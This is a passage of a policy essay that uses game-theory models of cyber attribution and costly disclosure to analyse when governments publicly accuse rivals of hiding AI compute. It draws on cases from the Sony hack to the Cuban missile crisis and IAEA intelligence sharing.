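Iran then improves its sensors so that it detects every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now look Saudi. A "Saudi" signal no longer proves that Saudi Arabia attacked, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which starts attacking at every opportunity. More of the "Israeli" signals now come from Saudi attacks, so when Iran sees one, it is only about 62% confident that Israel is guilty. It stops punishing Israel too, and Israel also starts attacking whenever it can. The chance of an attack in any round rises from 43% to 67%, which leaves Iran worse off than it was with the old sensors.

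Better evidence can make an attack more likely even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the US is willing to retaliate against attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, and then learns of a piece of code that only North Koreans use. An attack without the code now seems less likely to be North Korean, so the US responds to it less often. With the numbers Baliga and colleagues chose, the probability that North Korea attacks rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

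These results depend on the attackers knowing at least roughly what the defender can see. A defender that improves its intelligence secretly can only gain.

### Sony, the personnel files and the 2016 election

In late 2014, hackers broke into Sony Pictures and leaked its emails and intellectual property. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea. Many security experts doubted the claim, and their doubts faded only after the FBI provided more evidence in January. In 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer over the hack, so the FBI's original judgment has held up well.

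The US had no comparable target in North Korea to retaliate against, and it settled for public blame and largely symbolic sanctions. In the game, this matches the case of a victim that knows the culprit, cannot do it much harm, and accuses it because silence would look worse. The game has only two players, so it does not easily account for the experts' reaction. The FBI also had to convince outsiders who could not see its evidence, and it lost credibility for a few weeks even though it was apparently right.

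The US government was much quieter in 2015 about the theft of personnel and background-check files on 21.5 million people. Officials told reporters that they suspected China, but the administration made no formal accusation. Edwards and colleagues listed the theft among several cases of surprising US restraint. One explanation is that Washington had little to gain from complaining about something it also does. Spying on another government's employees is ordinary espionage, and Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, point out that few international rules cover espionage in peacetime. They advise governments that want to establish rules of conduct to start with something other than espionage.

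Washington regards the theft of commercial secrets as illegitimate. It accused China of such theft and indicted five Chinese military officers for it in 2014. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or support it. Reports soon afterwards described a steep drop in Chinese hacking of American companies. Edwards and colleagues suggest that China may have been vulnerable to blame over commercial theft. Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military at the time, which could account for some of the drop.

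The US government was slower to accuse Russia. The Washington Post reported in June 2016 that Russian hackers had got into the Democratic National Committee's network, but the government did not formally blame Russia until 7 October, a month before the election. Edwards and colleagues attribute the eventual accusation to growing public pressure, which made staying silent more damaging. They note that President Obama doubted that "public shaming" would work on Moscow, which fits the case of an attacker that blame would not hurt.

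The Senate Intelligence Committee later studied the delay. It found that the administration had worried that public warnings would themselves undermine confidence in the election, according to a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2020). The politicised climate and a delay in reaching a definitive attribution had also held the administration back. Talking Points Memo's *Senate Intel Releases Report On Obama Admin Response To Russian Interference* adds that, according to the committee's report, the administration feared appearing to help one candidate and provoking Russia into doing more. Senior officials warned Moscow privately, but Russia kept spreading stolen emails until Election Day.

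Most of these harms are missing from the blame game, where an accusation hurts the victim only if the attacker is invulnerable. The accusation would have damaged public confidence in the election even if it had hurt Russia badly. Adding a harm of this kind, d, raises the threshold to (C − n + d)/(g + C). With C at 10, g at 6, n at 2 and d at 4, the threshold is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The loss of an intelligence source also belongs in d, since the accuser suffers it whether or not the accusation hurts the accused.

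The blame game can explain all three cases, but perhaps too easily. The theft of the personnel files caused a large public outcry, which should have pushed the government to accuse. The model can explain the government's silence by assuming that the disadvantages of accusing were greater still, but the same assumption could explain any government's silence. The model is most useful for comparisons. Public pressure for a response to Russia was higher in October 2016 than in June, and the government moved toward accusing, as the formula implies.

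### What governments want from an accusation

Egloff and Smeets list several goals beyond deterrence. An accusation can set out what a government considers unacceptable, force the hackers to replace their tools, and alert other potential victims. Governments also make joint accusations to build a habit of working together, and intelligence agencies gain prestige and sometimes bigger budgets from accusations. Egloff and Smeets conclude that a government should choose its goal before an incident happens, and that accusing more often is not always better.

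Public accusations have a poor record of deterring states. Finnemore and Hollis (2020), in *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, found that accused states uniformly deny the charge or decline to comment, and do not change their behaviour. Part of their explanation, according to Kristen Eichensehr's review on Jotwell, is that shaming depends on an existing rule. A government accused of torture denies the facts because almost nobody defends torture, but governments often disagree about what the rules are online. Finnemore and Hollis therefore see many accusations as a first step towards creating a rule. The accuser calls some conduct wrong, other states agree or disagree, and a norm may develop over the years. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) makes a similar argument based on the responses to Iran's 2022 cyberattack on Albania.

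Students at Columbia University, whose work Egloff and Smeets cite, studied what nine hacker groups did after governments or companies exposed them. The exposures had "unequivocally failed" if the aim was to deter. The groups did pause their operations, which suggests that exposure made them spend some time and effort.

The best recent measurements suggest that publishing technical evidence disrupts hackers modestly at most. In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) took technical traces of hackers, such as the internet addresses they used, from two leading security companies. They searched for these traces in a year of traffic records from government networks, up to 150 days before and after each trace was published. Of the traces that turned up at all, 81% pointed to resources that the hackers had already abandoned by the publication date. Publication reduced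 the chance of a sighting on any given day by 3.2 percentage points, and the statistical model accounted for only 8.2% of the variation. Because the companies were sending technical details to customers, not publicly accusing a state as a government would, the study is better evidence about disruption than about shame.

Governments have been adding penalties to their accusations, with mixed success. Chatham House notes that Britain sanctioned 18 Russian military intelligence officers and three units in July 2025. The EU has diplomatic and economic measures for the same purpose but has used them less than it intended because its members struggle to agree.

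### What makes an accused party vulnerable over compute

An accusation over compute hurts most when the accuser or its allies control something the accused still needs. US law already barred DeepSeek from buying Blackwells, so Washington could not punish it by withdrawing permission to buy them. But once Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, DeepSeek could lose a possible supply of licensed chips. This is an argument for licensed sales, to be weighed against the warnings from McGuire and Khan, the former Biden officials who opposed them.

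Resellers and cloud companies in Southeast Asia are probably much more vulnerable than Chinese developers, because a company that rents out Nvidia chips may not survive losing access to Nvidia. If that threat deters the middlemen, it doesn't matter much that the final customer is beyond reach.

The Chinese government has less to fear from accusations under US export law, because it can contest the rule as well as the facts, as in the online disputes that Finnemore and Hollis describe. *When does shaming work*, a UChicago News article on research into why states criticise each other, reports that criticism from a rival is easy to dismiss, because leaders condemn rivals whether or not they care about the norm. Criticism from a partner is more credible, and the partner has more to lose by making it. A complaint from Malaysia about Chinese smuggling might therefore embarrass Beijing more than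 one from Washington, though Malaysia has much less reason to complain.

Egloff and Smeets argue that exposure hurts a state when it contradicts the image the state wants to project, and can even help when it confirms that image. China may also be vulnerable in this way, because it wants to be seen as building AI on its own hardware. Reports that its best-known models depended on smuggled American chips damage that image, although they also suggest that American export controls don't work.

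How much an accusation hurts a state depends on how closely it ties the state to the violation. Egloff and Smeets use a ten-step scale by the cyber policy scholar Jason Healey, which runs from a government that helps to stop hackers on its territory to one that conducts the attack with its own forces. At the third step, a government knows about private hackers but takes no official action. The September 2026 distillation advisory, which alleged "likely" Chinese government awareness, falls at about that step. The FBI official's description of the Chinese government as the customer for smuggled servers falls much higher.

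RUSI, a British defence think tank, has published a proposal for handling cyberattacks that would suit such cases. It would let the UK publicly identify the people responsible and respond to them without holding a state legally responsible. The US already does much the same over chips. It names companies and can blacklist them without proving that officials in Beijing were involved.

### What the accuser gains and risks

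The Commerce Department can blacklist a company without accusing anyone in public, so the gain from a public accusation comes mostly from how others react. It gives the Netherlands or Taiwan a reason to tighten its own controls, and makes it harder for a country that hosts resellers to say it knew nothing. Whether allies act will depend on how far they believe the accusation, and the EU's difficulties over cyber sanctions suggest that governments can be slow to respond even when they agree on the facts.

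An accusation may be useful at home even if the accused suffers nothing. On the day the DeepSeek claim appeared, McGuire and Khan cited it as an argument against H200 sales, and that debate benefits officials who want tighter export rules. In the blame game, a reward for accusing affects the decision in the same way as a penalty for silence, so a domestic reward of 4 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, as raising n from 2 to 6 did. This suggests that officials will accuse on weaker evidence when a decision on export rules is pending.

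For Washington, the main risks of accusing China in public are retaliation and lost diplomacy. China dominates the refining of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and restricted their export in 2025. In June the administration chose not to blacklist DeepSeek and the other firms in order to avoid friction with Beijing.

Speaking anonymously can reduce these risks. An unnamed official can start the domestic debate without committing the government, although the claim is worth less to allies. If anonymity cuts C from 10 to 4 and g from 6 to 4 while n stays at 2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This may be why unnamed officials made the claims about both DeepSeek and Megaspeed.

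### A hidden data center is still there next month

The cyber models treat an attack as a single event, in which the attacker gains G and the victim then decides how to respond. Hidden compute is a continuing condition, because the chips keep training and running models until someone removes them or they wear out. Although some cyber espionage also lasts for months, this difference changes the accuser's decision in several ways.

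Staying silent does the accuser more harm over time, as the rival gets more use out of the chips and the risk of a leak to the press grows. If this harm, n, starts at 2 and rises by 1 each month, with C at 10 and g at 6, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in four months. The accuser's evidence may well improve over the same months. This makes waiting more attractive than it would be after a cyberattack, until the chips have done most of what the accuser feared. For example, an accusation could not undo the training of DeepSeek's V4 once it was finished.

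An accusation can also stop conduct that is still under way, which makes it worth more than one made after the conduct has ended. How much it achieves depends on how quickly the accused can move. A state cannot relocate a large data center, but it can truck away the racks, and a company renting chips abroad can end the contract and start another elsewhere. In the study by Bouwman and colleagues, hackers had abandoned most of the resources before anyone published them, and chip renters could move on nearly as early.

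Outsiders can check a claim about a building for as long as the building is there, so a false accusation is riskier if the accuser names a site. The accuser risks much less with a false claim about "a data center in Inner Mongolia", which is about as precise as the DeepSeek claim was.

Analysts may know from the start who owns a suspicious data center but not whether it contains any forbidden chips, whereas the victim of a cyberattack can normally see the damage and has to work out who did it. The most likely mistake with a data center is therefore a false alarm. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence, so a government that wants to deter hidden data centers should work on ruling out the innocent ones.

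Identifying the user is again the problem when the chips are abroad. If Malaysia reported every Blackwell rack on its territory but not who was using it, Washington would detect far more chips without knowing which Chinese company, if any, to hold responsible. This resembles the case of Iran's improved sensors, and the companies that attracted the least suspicion would benefit most. A register of customers would avoid the problem.

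The fingerprints that Unemployment Labs found in the weights of Chinese models could create the North Korean problem again. If officials come to expect a fingerprint in every model trained on Blackwells, they may hesitate to accuse a developer whose model has none, even when shipping records suggest smuggling. Chinese developers can read the published method, which identifies the chip that generated a model's starting weights. A developer could avoid a Blackwell fingerprint by generating those weights on another chip and then training on Blackwells.

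## Evidence of hidden compute and the cost of revealing it

A government that accuses a rival over AI compute must also decide how much of its evidence to show. This depends on what the evidence can establish and what the rival would learn from seeing it.

### Satellite images and electricity records

Satellites can find a large data center without help from the country it is in. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce AI agreements, estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites that use about 10 megawatts of power or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts recognise such sites by their cooling. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need an array of cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a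 row of them beside a small building is unusual.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually has air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like the air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to pick out data centers in satellite images, and it found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Those four misses are weak evidence about sites of 5 or 8 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But the limit only applies if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think analysts can rule out a hidden site of even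 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Images of a large site don't show the chips inside, so it may be an ordinary cloud data center, or it may hold Chinese-made chips or licensed H200s.

Electricity records can help confirm what an image suggests. An AI cluster draws heavy power at a nearly constant rate, day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, as do cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 of those mines in the United States alone. The records can also be hard to get, because a Chinese utility is unlikely to help Washington investigate a Chinese company. They would probably have to come from an informant or a hacked computer, a source the accuser would also need to protect.

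### Chip sales records

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Inspectors could count chips at the few companies that make them, which would measure what an agreement restricts more directly than counting buildings.

Outsiders can already do much of this counting. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

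Analysts often know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The facilities Epoch AI has identified house just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

A sales record can show that a company bought a certain number of chips on a certain date, and a serial number can tie a particular machine to its first buyer. But the record gives little information about what happened to the chips afterward. The buyer may have resold them lawfully, or installed them in a third country and rented them out. Untraced chips were not necessarily smuggled, since small buyers have no particular reason to announce what they own.

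An accuser would lose nothing by citing records that journalists have already described, such as the Shanghai loan papers that list a rack of Blackwells. It would lose much more by revealing an invoice leaked from inside a smuggling network.

### What this means for a small site

The clusters in the best-known accusations are probably too small for satellites to detect reliably. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 2,500 Blackwells that DeepSeek may have used for V4-Pro need about 5 megawatts. That is half the detection limit, so an analyst could expect to see the site from orbit only if it also held thousands of other chips. The 36,000 or so Blackwells reportedly bound for Malaysian data centers would need about 70 megawatts, which is easy to detect unless the owners spread the chips over many sites.

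A government that claims to have found 2,000 forbidden chips in a particular building needs documents, informants or intercepted messages to know what is inside, and these are the kinds of evidence governments least like to show. A third country that checks the claim with its own satellites will probably see nothing unusual, whether the claim is true or false.

Honest mistakes are also more likely with small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and calculate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 above 1 megawatt. An analyst who wrongly suspects 1% of innocent data centers would make at most about 13 mistakes among those above 10 megawatts, but might make 300 among those above 1 megawatt. These figures exclude mistakes about hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, which look similar from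 outside.

Neither the accuser nor the accused can use the chip count to show whether a small site exists, because a million untraced chips would fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips or 1,000 sites of 1,000. The count is more useful for limiting claims about the total. If a government alleged that a rival had five million hidden chips, the count would be strong evidence against the allegation.

The problem gets worse if an agreement also restricts research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to work out around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. Governments could accuse each other of breaking a ban on such work with little risk of being proved wrong.

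### Insiders, intercepted messages and released models

An employee can report which chips a site holds, who ordered them and whether officials knew. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of AI agreement. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. He estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a large secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group, unless AI systems did most of the research.

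Informants can be wrong or may be repeating office rumours. A reward attracts honest witnesses, but also people who want the money or have a grudge against their employer.

Intercepted messages can show who gave an order and why, so they are especially useful for showing that a government took part in a company's smuggling, which invoices seldom reveal. But people boast and exaggerate in private, and a message about "the Nvidia order" may be about a lawful purchase. A government that publishes a transcript also reveals which phone or email account it can read. Intercepting a data center's traffic is less useful, because the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building.

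A released model is the only one of these kinds of evidence that the accused provides voluntarily. The traces that DePue found in V4's weights do not rule out lawful rental of compute abroad. Scher also lists testing models for improvements that the developer's known work does not explain, but a sudden improvement might come from a new method or distillation rather than undeclared compute. Anyone can repeat tests on published weights, so the accuser has no informant to protect, though developers learn what analysts look for.

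| Evidence | What it can establish | Innocent explanation that may remain | What the accused learns if the accuser shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large data center exists and can use roughly so much power | An ordinary cloud site, or licensed or Chinese-made chips | The accuser is watching the site, and how sharp its pictures are |
| Power records | A heavy, constant load | A factory, hospital or cryptocurrency mine | Somebody with access to the utility's records is passing them on |
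| Chip sales records | Who bought which chips, and when | Lawful resale, or rental abroad | Which company, bank or customs office the records came from |
| Insiders | Which chips, for what purpose, and who knew | Error, rumour, a grudge or hope of a reward | Which few people could have talked |
| Intercepted messages | Orders, intentions and officials' involvement | A boast, or talk about a lawful purchase | Which channel the accuser can read |
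| Traces in a released model | The type of chip that generated the starting weights | Lawful use of chips abroad | What analysts look for in a model |

### Why governments can't just leave out the sensitive parts

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson say a state faces a "disclosure dilemma" when it can prove a violation only by revealing sensitive information. The state gains if the proof persuades others, and loses if people change their behaviour after seeing it. There is no dilemma if the state doesn't want to expose the violator, or if nobody can make harmful use of what it reveals.

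Revealing evidence can lead the accused to destroy it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that showed Serbian leaders they should go back and destroy the mass graves. A government that publishes satellite pictures of one country's secret nuclear site also shows other countries with secret sites what its satellites can detect.

To avoid revealing how it reached a conclusion, a government can announce the conclusion alone, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. Other governments often need the missing details before they can act, for example to bring a prosecution or send an investigator to the right place. They also know that the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome, so without the details they have little reason to trust the accuser.

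Both problems came up in June 2019, as Carnegie and Carson described in Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*. The US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia had conducted nuclear tests with an explosive yield, but gave no details, and Moscow called the claim a "crude provocation". That month, the US military also released a video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a damaged oil tanker. Even some allies doubted the video showed what Washington claimed. An accuser can therefore give up some secrecy and still fail to convince people if the evidence needs interpretation, as pictures of a data center usually do.

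### A model of costly disclosure

Economists have worked out what an audience should conclude when somebody withholds evidence. They mostly had companies and investors in mind, but their reasoning also applies to governments. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers in 1981, that if showing evidence is free and everyone knows it exists, its holder ends up showing it, however weak it is. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. In 1985 Ronald Dye examined what happens when the audience doesn't know whether any evidence exists.

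Suppose a government has accused a rival of hiding compute, and everyone knows it has a file of evidence. Let the strength of the file be the probability a neutral reader would give the accusation. Before seeing the file, the audience considers every strength from 0 to 1 equally likely, so it expects a strength of 0.5 on average. The government wants the audience to believe the accusation as much as possible, but loses c by showing the file.

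If c is zero and the audience guesses that a hidden file is worth 0.5, any government with a file above 0.5 does better to show it. The audience understands this, so it assumes that a hidden file lies between 0 and 0.5 and lowers its guess to 0.25. Any government with a file above 0.25 then wants to show it, and the guess falls to 0.125. This continues until the audience treats a hidden file as worthless and every government with a file above 0 shows it.

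Now let showing the file cost something. There is some strength t at which the government doesn't care whether it shows the file or not. Hidden files lie between 0 and t, so the audience's guess about a hidden file is t/2. If the government shows a file of strength t, it ends up with t − c. The two are equal when

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

The government shows any file stronger than 2c and hides the rest.

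| Cost of showing the file (c) | The government shows files stronger than | Share of files shown | Audience's belief if the file stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | Shows none | 0% | 0.5 |

When the cost of revealing evidence is 0.5, a government gains nothing by showing even perfect proof. The audience would fully believe the accusation, but the government would end up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as it gets by keeping quiet.

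An audience should therefore ask how much the accuser would lose by showing its evidence. If a government says it has bought a commercial satellite photograph of a hidden data center but won't release it, c is almost zero and the photograph probably shows very little. If the evidence comes from an informant inside the company, a refusal to release it tells the audience almost nothing about how good the evidence is. The official who would not say how Washington knew about DeepSeek's Blackwells may have been in this position. But outsiders can only guess at c, and an accuser with weak evidence has a strong incentive to make them think it is high.

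The model assumes that c is the same for every file and that readers can recognise genuine evidence. In practice, the best evidence often costs the most to show. Suppose an accuser has a photograph that would raise the audience's belief to 0.6 and costs 0.1 to show, and an agent's report that would raise it to 0.9 but costs 0.6. Ignoring what the audience might infer about any other evidence, the photograph is worth 0.5 after costs and the report 0.3, so the accuser should publish the photograph and keep the report secret, even though the report is stronger evidence.

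An innocent party can face a similar choice when it wants to clear its name. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its firms' input costs, saying this would hurt the firms commercially. According to Carnegie and Carson, the EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding a violation. An AI company accused of using smuggled chips might have records that would clear it but also reveal its customers or how it trains its models.

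### When nobody knows whether there is any evidence

Outsiders often don't know whether a government has a file. Dye's version of the problem covers this case. Suppose the audience thinks there is a 75% chance that the government has a file and a 25% chance that it knows no more than everyone else. In the second case, the audience's best guess remains 0.5. Assume again that the government loses nothing by showing the file.

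The government now hides some evidence even though showing it carries no penalty. If its file has a strength of 0.2, it can stay quiet and the audience may take it for a government with no file. It shows only files stronger than one third. The audience sees no file either because the government never had one, which has a 25% chance, or because it is hiding a weak one, which also has a 25% chance (a third of 75%). The average belief is 1/2 in the first case and 1/6 in the second, so the audience's overall guess is 1/3. A government whose file is exactly one third therefore gains nothing by showing it.

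If p is the probability that the government has a file, the general formula is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

As p approaches 1, t falls to 0 and the government shows everything, as in the free version of the original model. As p approaches 0, t rises to 0.5.

A cost of revealing a file makes the government hide even more. When p, the audience's probability that a file exists, is 75% and the cost c is 0.1, the government shows only files stronger than about 0.44, compared with 0.2 when the audience is certain that a file exists. In both cases, it shows nothing once c reaches 0.5.

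A government that boasts of secret evidence raises p, the audience's estimate of the chance that it has any, and this can backfire if it then shows nothing. When the government would lose nothing by showing its evidence and p is 75%, silence leaves the audience believing there is a one-in-three chance that the accusation is true. If the boast convinces everyone that the evidence exists, silence reduces that chance to zero. An accuser with weak evidence does better if it never makes clear whether it has any, which may be one reason governments use anonymous briefings that cite no particular source.

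### Cuba in 1962 and Ukraine in 2022

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the UN Security Council U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The US government deliberately did not reveal the role of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had been passing secrets to the Americans and the British. His material had helped American analysts recognise the missiles in the photographs.

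Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, suggests that the photographs were easier to release because the Soviets already knew about the U-2 and what it could do. They had shot one down in 1960. Revealing Penkovsky would have endangered his life, although Soviet officers had already arrested him three days before Stevenson's presentation. The Soviet government executed him the following May.

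Publicizing the photographs still did more harm to US intelligence than Harrington's account implies. Carnegie and Carson quote two CIA memos from March 1963. According to one, after so much publicity, "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In the other, the agency's director pointed to a study that had found damage to US intelligence collection. A rival may know that a spy plane exists without knowing how well its operators can read the pictures. A government that publishes a satellite image of a data center would have the same problem, even though everyone knows it has satellites.

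Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, US officials publicised secret intelligence about Russian plans but mostly withheld how they had got it. Anyone could see the troops near the border in commercial satellite pictures, but the intelligence was about what Russia meant to do with them, and many Europeans were sceptical. In November 2021 an unnamed European diplomat told reporters there was still no sign that President Putin intended to invade.

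In the model's terms, the disclosures stated conclusions without the evidence file. National Intelligence University (2024), a US government institution, credits them with giving allies time to plan evacuation routes, find alternative suppliers and work together on cyber defence, without exposing sources and methods. Those benefits depended on allies taking the warnings seriously before Russia's invasion proved them right. Harrington, writing a few days after the invasion began, thought it was too early to know whether the disclosures had helped to unite Western governments against Russia.

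Some claims were harder to confirm, such as US officials' allegation that Russia planned to release a fake video as a pretext for invading. Harrington asked what people should conclude if no such video appeared. The intelligence might have been wrong, or Russia might have dropped the plan because the US had exposed it. An accuser who warns that a company is about to shut down a hidden cluster would face the same difficulty if inspectors then found an empty building.

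An accusation over compute is harder to prove than either of these. Photographs of a data center don't show forbidden chips the way the U-2 pictures showed missiles, and a hidden training run doesn't end in an event as visible as an invasion. The nearest equivalent is the release of a model, such as DeepSeek's V4, whose weights later supported the US claim about Blackwells. An accuser that is right and expects the developer to publish its weights can keep its sources secret and wait for the release. That won't work against a developer that keeps its weights private, or against a military project.

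### Showing the evidence to inspectors

A government can also show its evidence only to people it trusts, but these may not be the people it needs to persuade. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose Board of Governors votes on how to treat a suspected violator. Washington might trust only a few members, such as the United Kingdom and Australia, with raw intelligence, but also need the votes of countries like Ghana and Estonia.

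The proposed solution is for states to give the intelligence to the international body in confidence. Its experts check the material against other sources and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. In the model, this lowers c while keeping most of the gain from persuasion. If c falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the share of files governments are willing to show rises from 20% to 80%.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, used the IAEA to test whether states share more intelligence with an agency that can protect it. After the 1991 Gulf War the agency began to rely more on information from others, according to Carnegie Endowment (2012), and strengthened its protection of intelligence. Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on the intelligence states had given the agency and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. Their published data files draw on documents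 from the CIA, the IAEA, the US National Archives, the National Security Archive and the Wilson Center. After the agency improved its protection, states shared more intelligence than before, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The change coincided with the end of the Cold War, which could have produced both results even without better safes and stricter rules. The United States and Russia had less reason to shield allies from scrutiny, and some countries had less reason to want nuclear weapons. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 also gave governments a new reason to share what they knew. Carnegie and Carson discuss the end of the Cold War as an alternative explanation in their book, but it is hard to separate the causes completely with one agency and one main turning point. The finding about sharing seems more secure than the one about facilities, because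 governments decide whether to build facilities for many reasons besides the risk of exposure.

Secret sharing is also hard to measure because researchers can count only the cases that have come to light. Governments have declassified less from recent decades, so the data may miss more of the later sharing and understate the increase. Greater press interest in the IAEA since the 1990s could have had the opposite effect.

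War crimes trials provide some further support. The United States at first held back intelligence linking senior Yugoslav leaders to atrocities. After the international tribunal adopted procedures to protect such material, Washington shared enough to help prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, according to Carnegie and Carson. They also found that almost half of the international organisations they examined had some way of handling confidential information.

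The protection doesn't have to be perfect. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members used the systems anyway because the protection still kept out almost everyone else.

Even with a confidential channel, governments can give inspectors evidence about rivals and withhold evidence about friends, and nobody else will know what is missing. Intelligence ties can also damage an inspecting body's reputation, although Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, judged intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements.

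For now, Washington can only brief other governments privately about AI compute. A briefing for Dutch or Taiwanese officials could persuade them to tighten their export rules without alerting the smugglers. Briefing Malaysia would be riskier. Washington would need Malaysian help to inspect data centers there, but would probably hesitate to give Malaysian officials anything that could identify an informant.

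## Silence and deliberate vagueness about known violations

A government may keep quiet about a violation even when it could publish its proof without losing a source. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, sent President Nixon a memo about Israel's secret nuclear weapons. He did not think Washington could make Israel give them up, and he warned that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He argued that the international consequences would begin only when the weapons became public knowledge.

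### When exposure spreads the violation

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) models this reasoning as a game with three states. An enforcer, such as the United States, wants as many states as possible to follow a rule. A violator secretly breaks it. The enforcer finds out, but a third state does not. The enforcer can publish what it knows or hide it, and hiding it hurts the enforcer a little because the secret may come out later. If the enforcer publishes, the violator either complies and escapes punishment or continues and faces it. The third state then decides whether to break the rule too.

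Publicity can push the third state into a violation in two ways. Under the pessimism mechanism, the state learns that cheating is more common than it thought, so it expects less disgrace if it cheats. Under the threat mechanism, the state learns that a rival has a dangerous weapon and wants one for its own defence.

The enforcer should therefore hide a violation only if the violator won't back down and publicity would lead others to copy it. If the violator will back down, exposure removes the danger and makes the rule look strong. If nobody would copy the violation, the enforcer gains nothing by hiding it. The table also shows where Carnegie and Carson place the 13 nuclear weapons programmes they studied.

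| | Violator likely to back down | Violator unlikely to back down |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others follow** | Publish (Algeria, Libya) | Publish (Argentina, Brazil) |
| **High risk that others follow** | Publish (Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan) | Hide (India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa) |

Hiding a violation keeps a third state compliant only if that state isn't already very suspicious. Suppose that keeping the rule leaves it 4 better off than cheating if its rival also complies, but 6 worse off if its rival cheats. If it knows its rival is cheating, it cheats too. If it has to guess, it keeps the rule as long as it puts the chance of a hidden violation below 40%. A state that already puts the chance at 50% will cheat whether or not the enforcer discloses the violation.

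Carnegie and Carson's formal model supports only the threat mechanism. It assumes that a state's benefit from keeping the rule stays the same however many others keep it, so the third state reacts only because it wants to match its rival's weapon. The case for pessimism rests on their verbal argument and on research on subjects such as tax evasion, where people who learn that many others cheat become more likely to cheat.

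### Thirteen nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson tested the model on nuclear weapons programmes active after 1967 that the owner had not revealed by a test or an announcement. They used internal US documents to judge whether American officials expected the violator to give in. They rated the regional danger low if officials expected no other state to follow, medium if they expected one, and high if they expected several. They treated the rule against new nuclear states as fragile until 1978 and strong from 1991. They counted a case as publicity if Washington shared its information with other governments, an international body or the press, including through authorised leaks.

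All 13 cases fit the prediction. In the Israeli case, officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and that distant countries would be less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 1969, Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that kept Israel's weapons officially unacknowledged. The New York Times reported on them the following year, but Washington hoped enough doubt would remain.

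American officials also expected Brazil to resist pressure. However, only Argentina was likely to follow Brazil, and the two were already discussing nuclear energy. Washington did not hide Brazil's programme. South Korea depended on American loans, trade and military protection. In 1975 and 1976 American officials quietly alerted its potential suppliers, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to withhold loans and military aid. South Korea suspended its talks on buying a plant to extract plutonium in January 1976 and its formal weapons programme that December.

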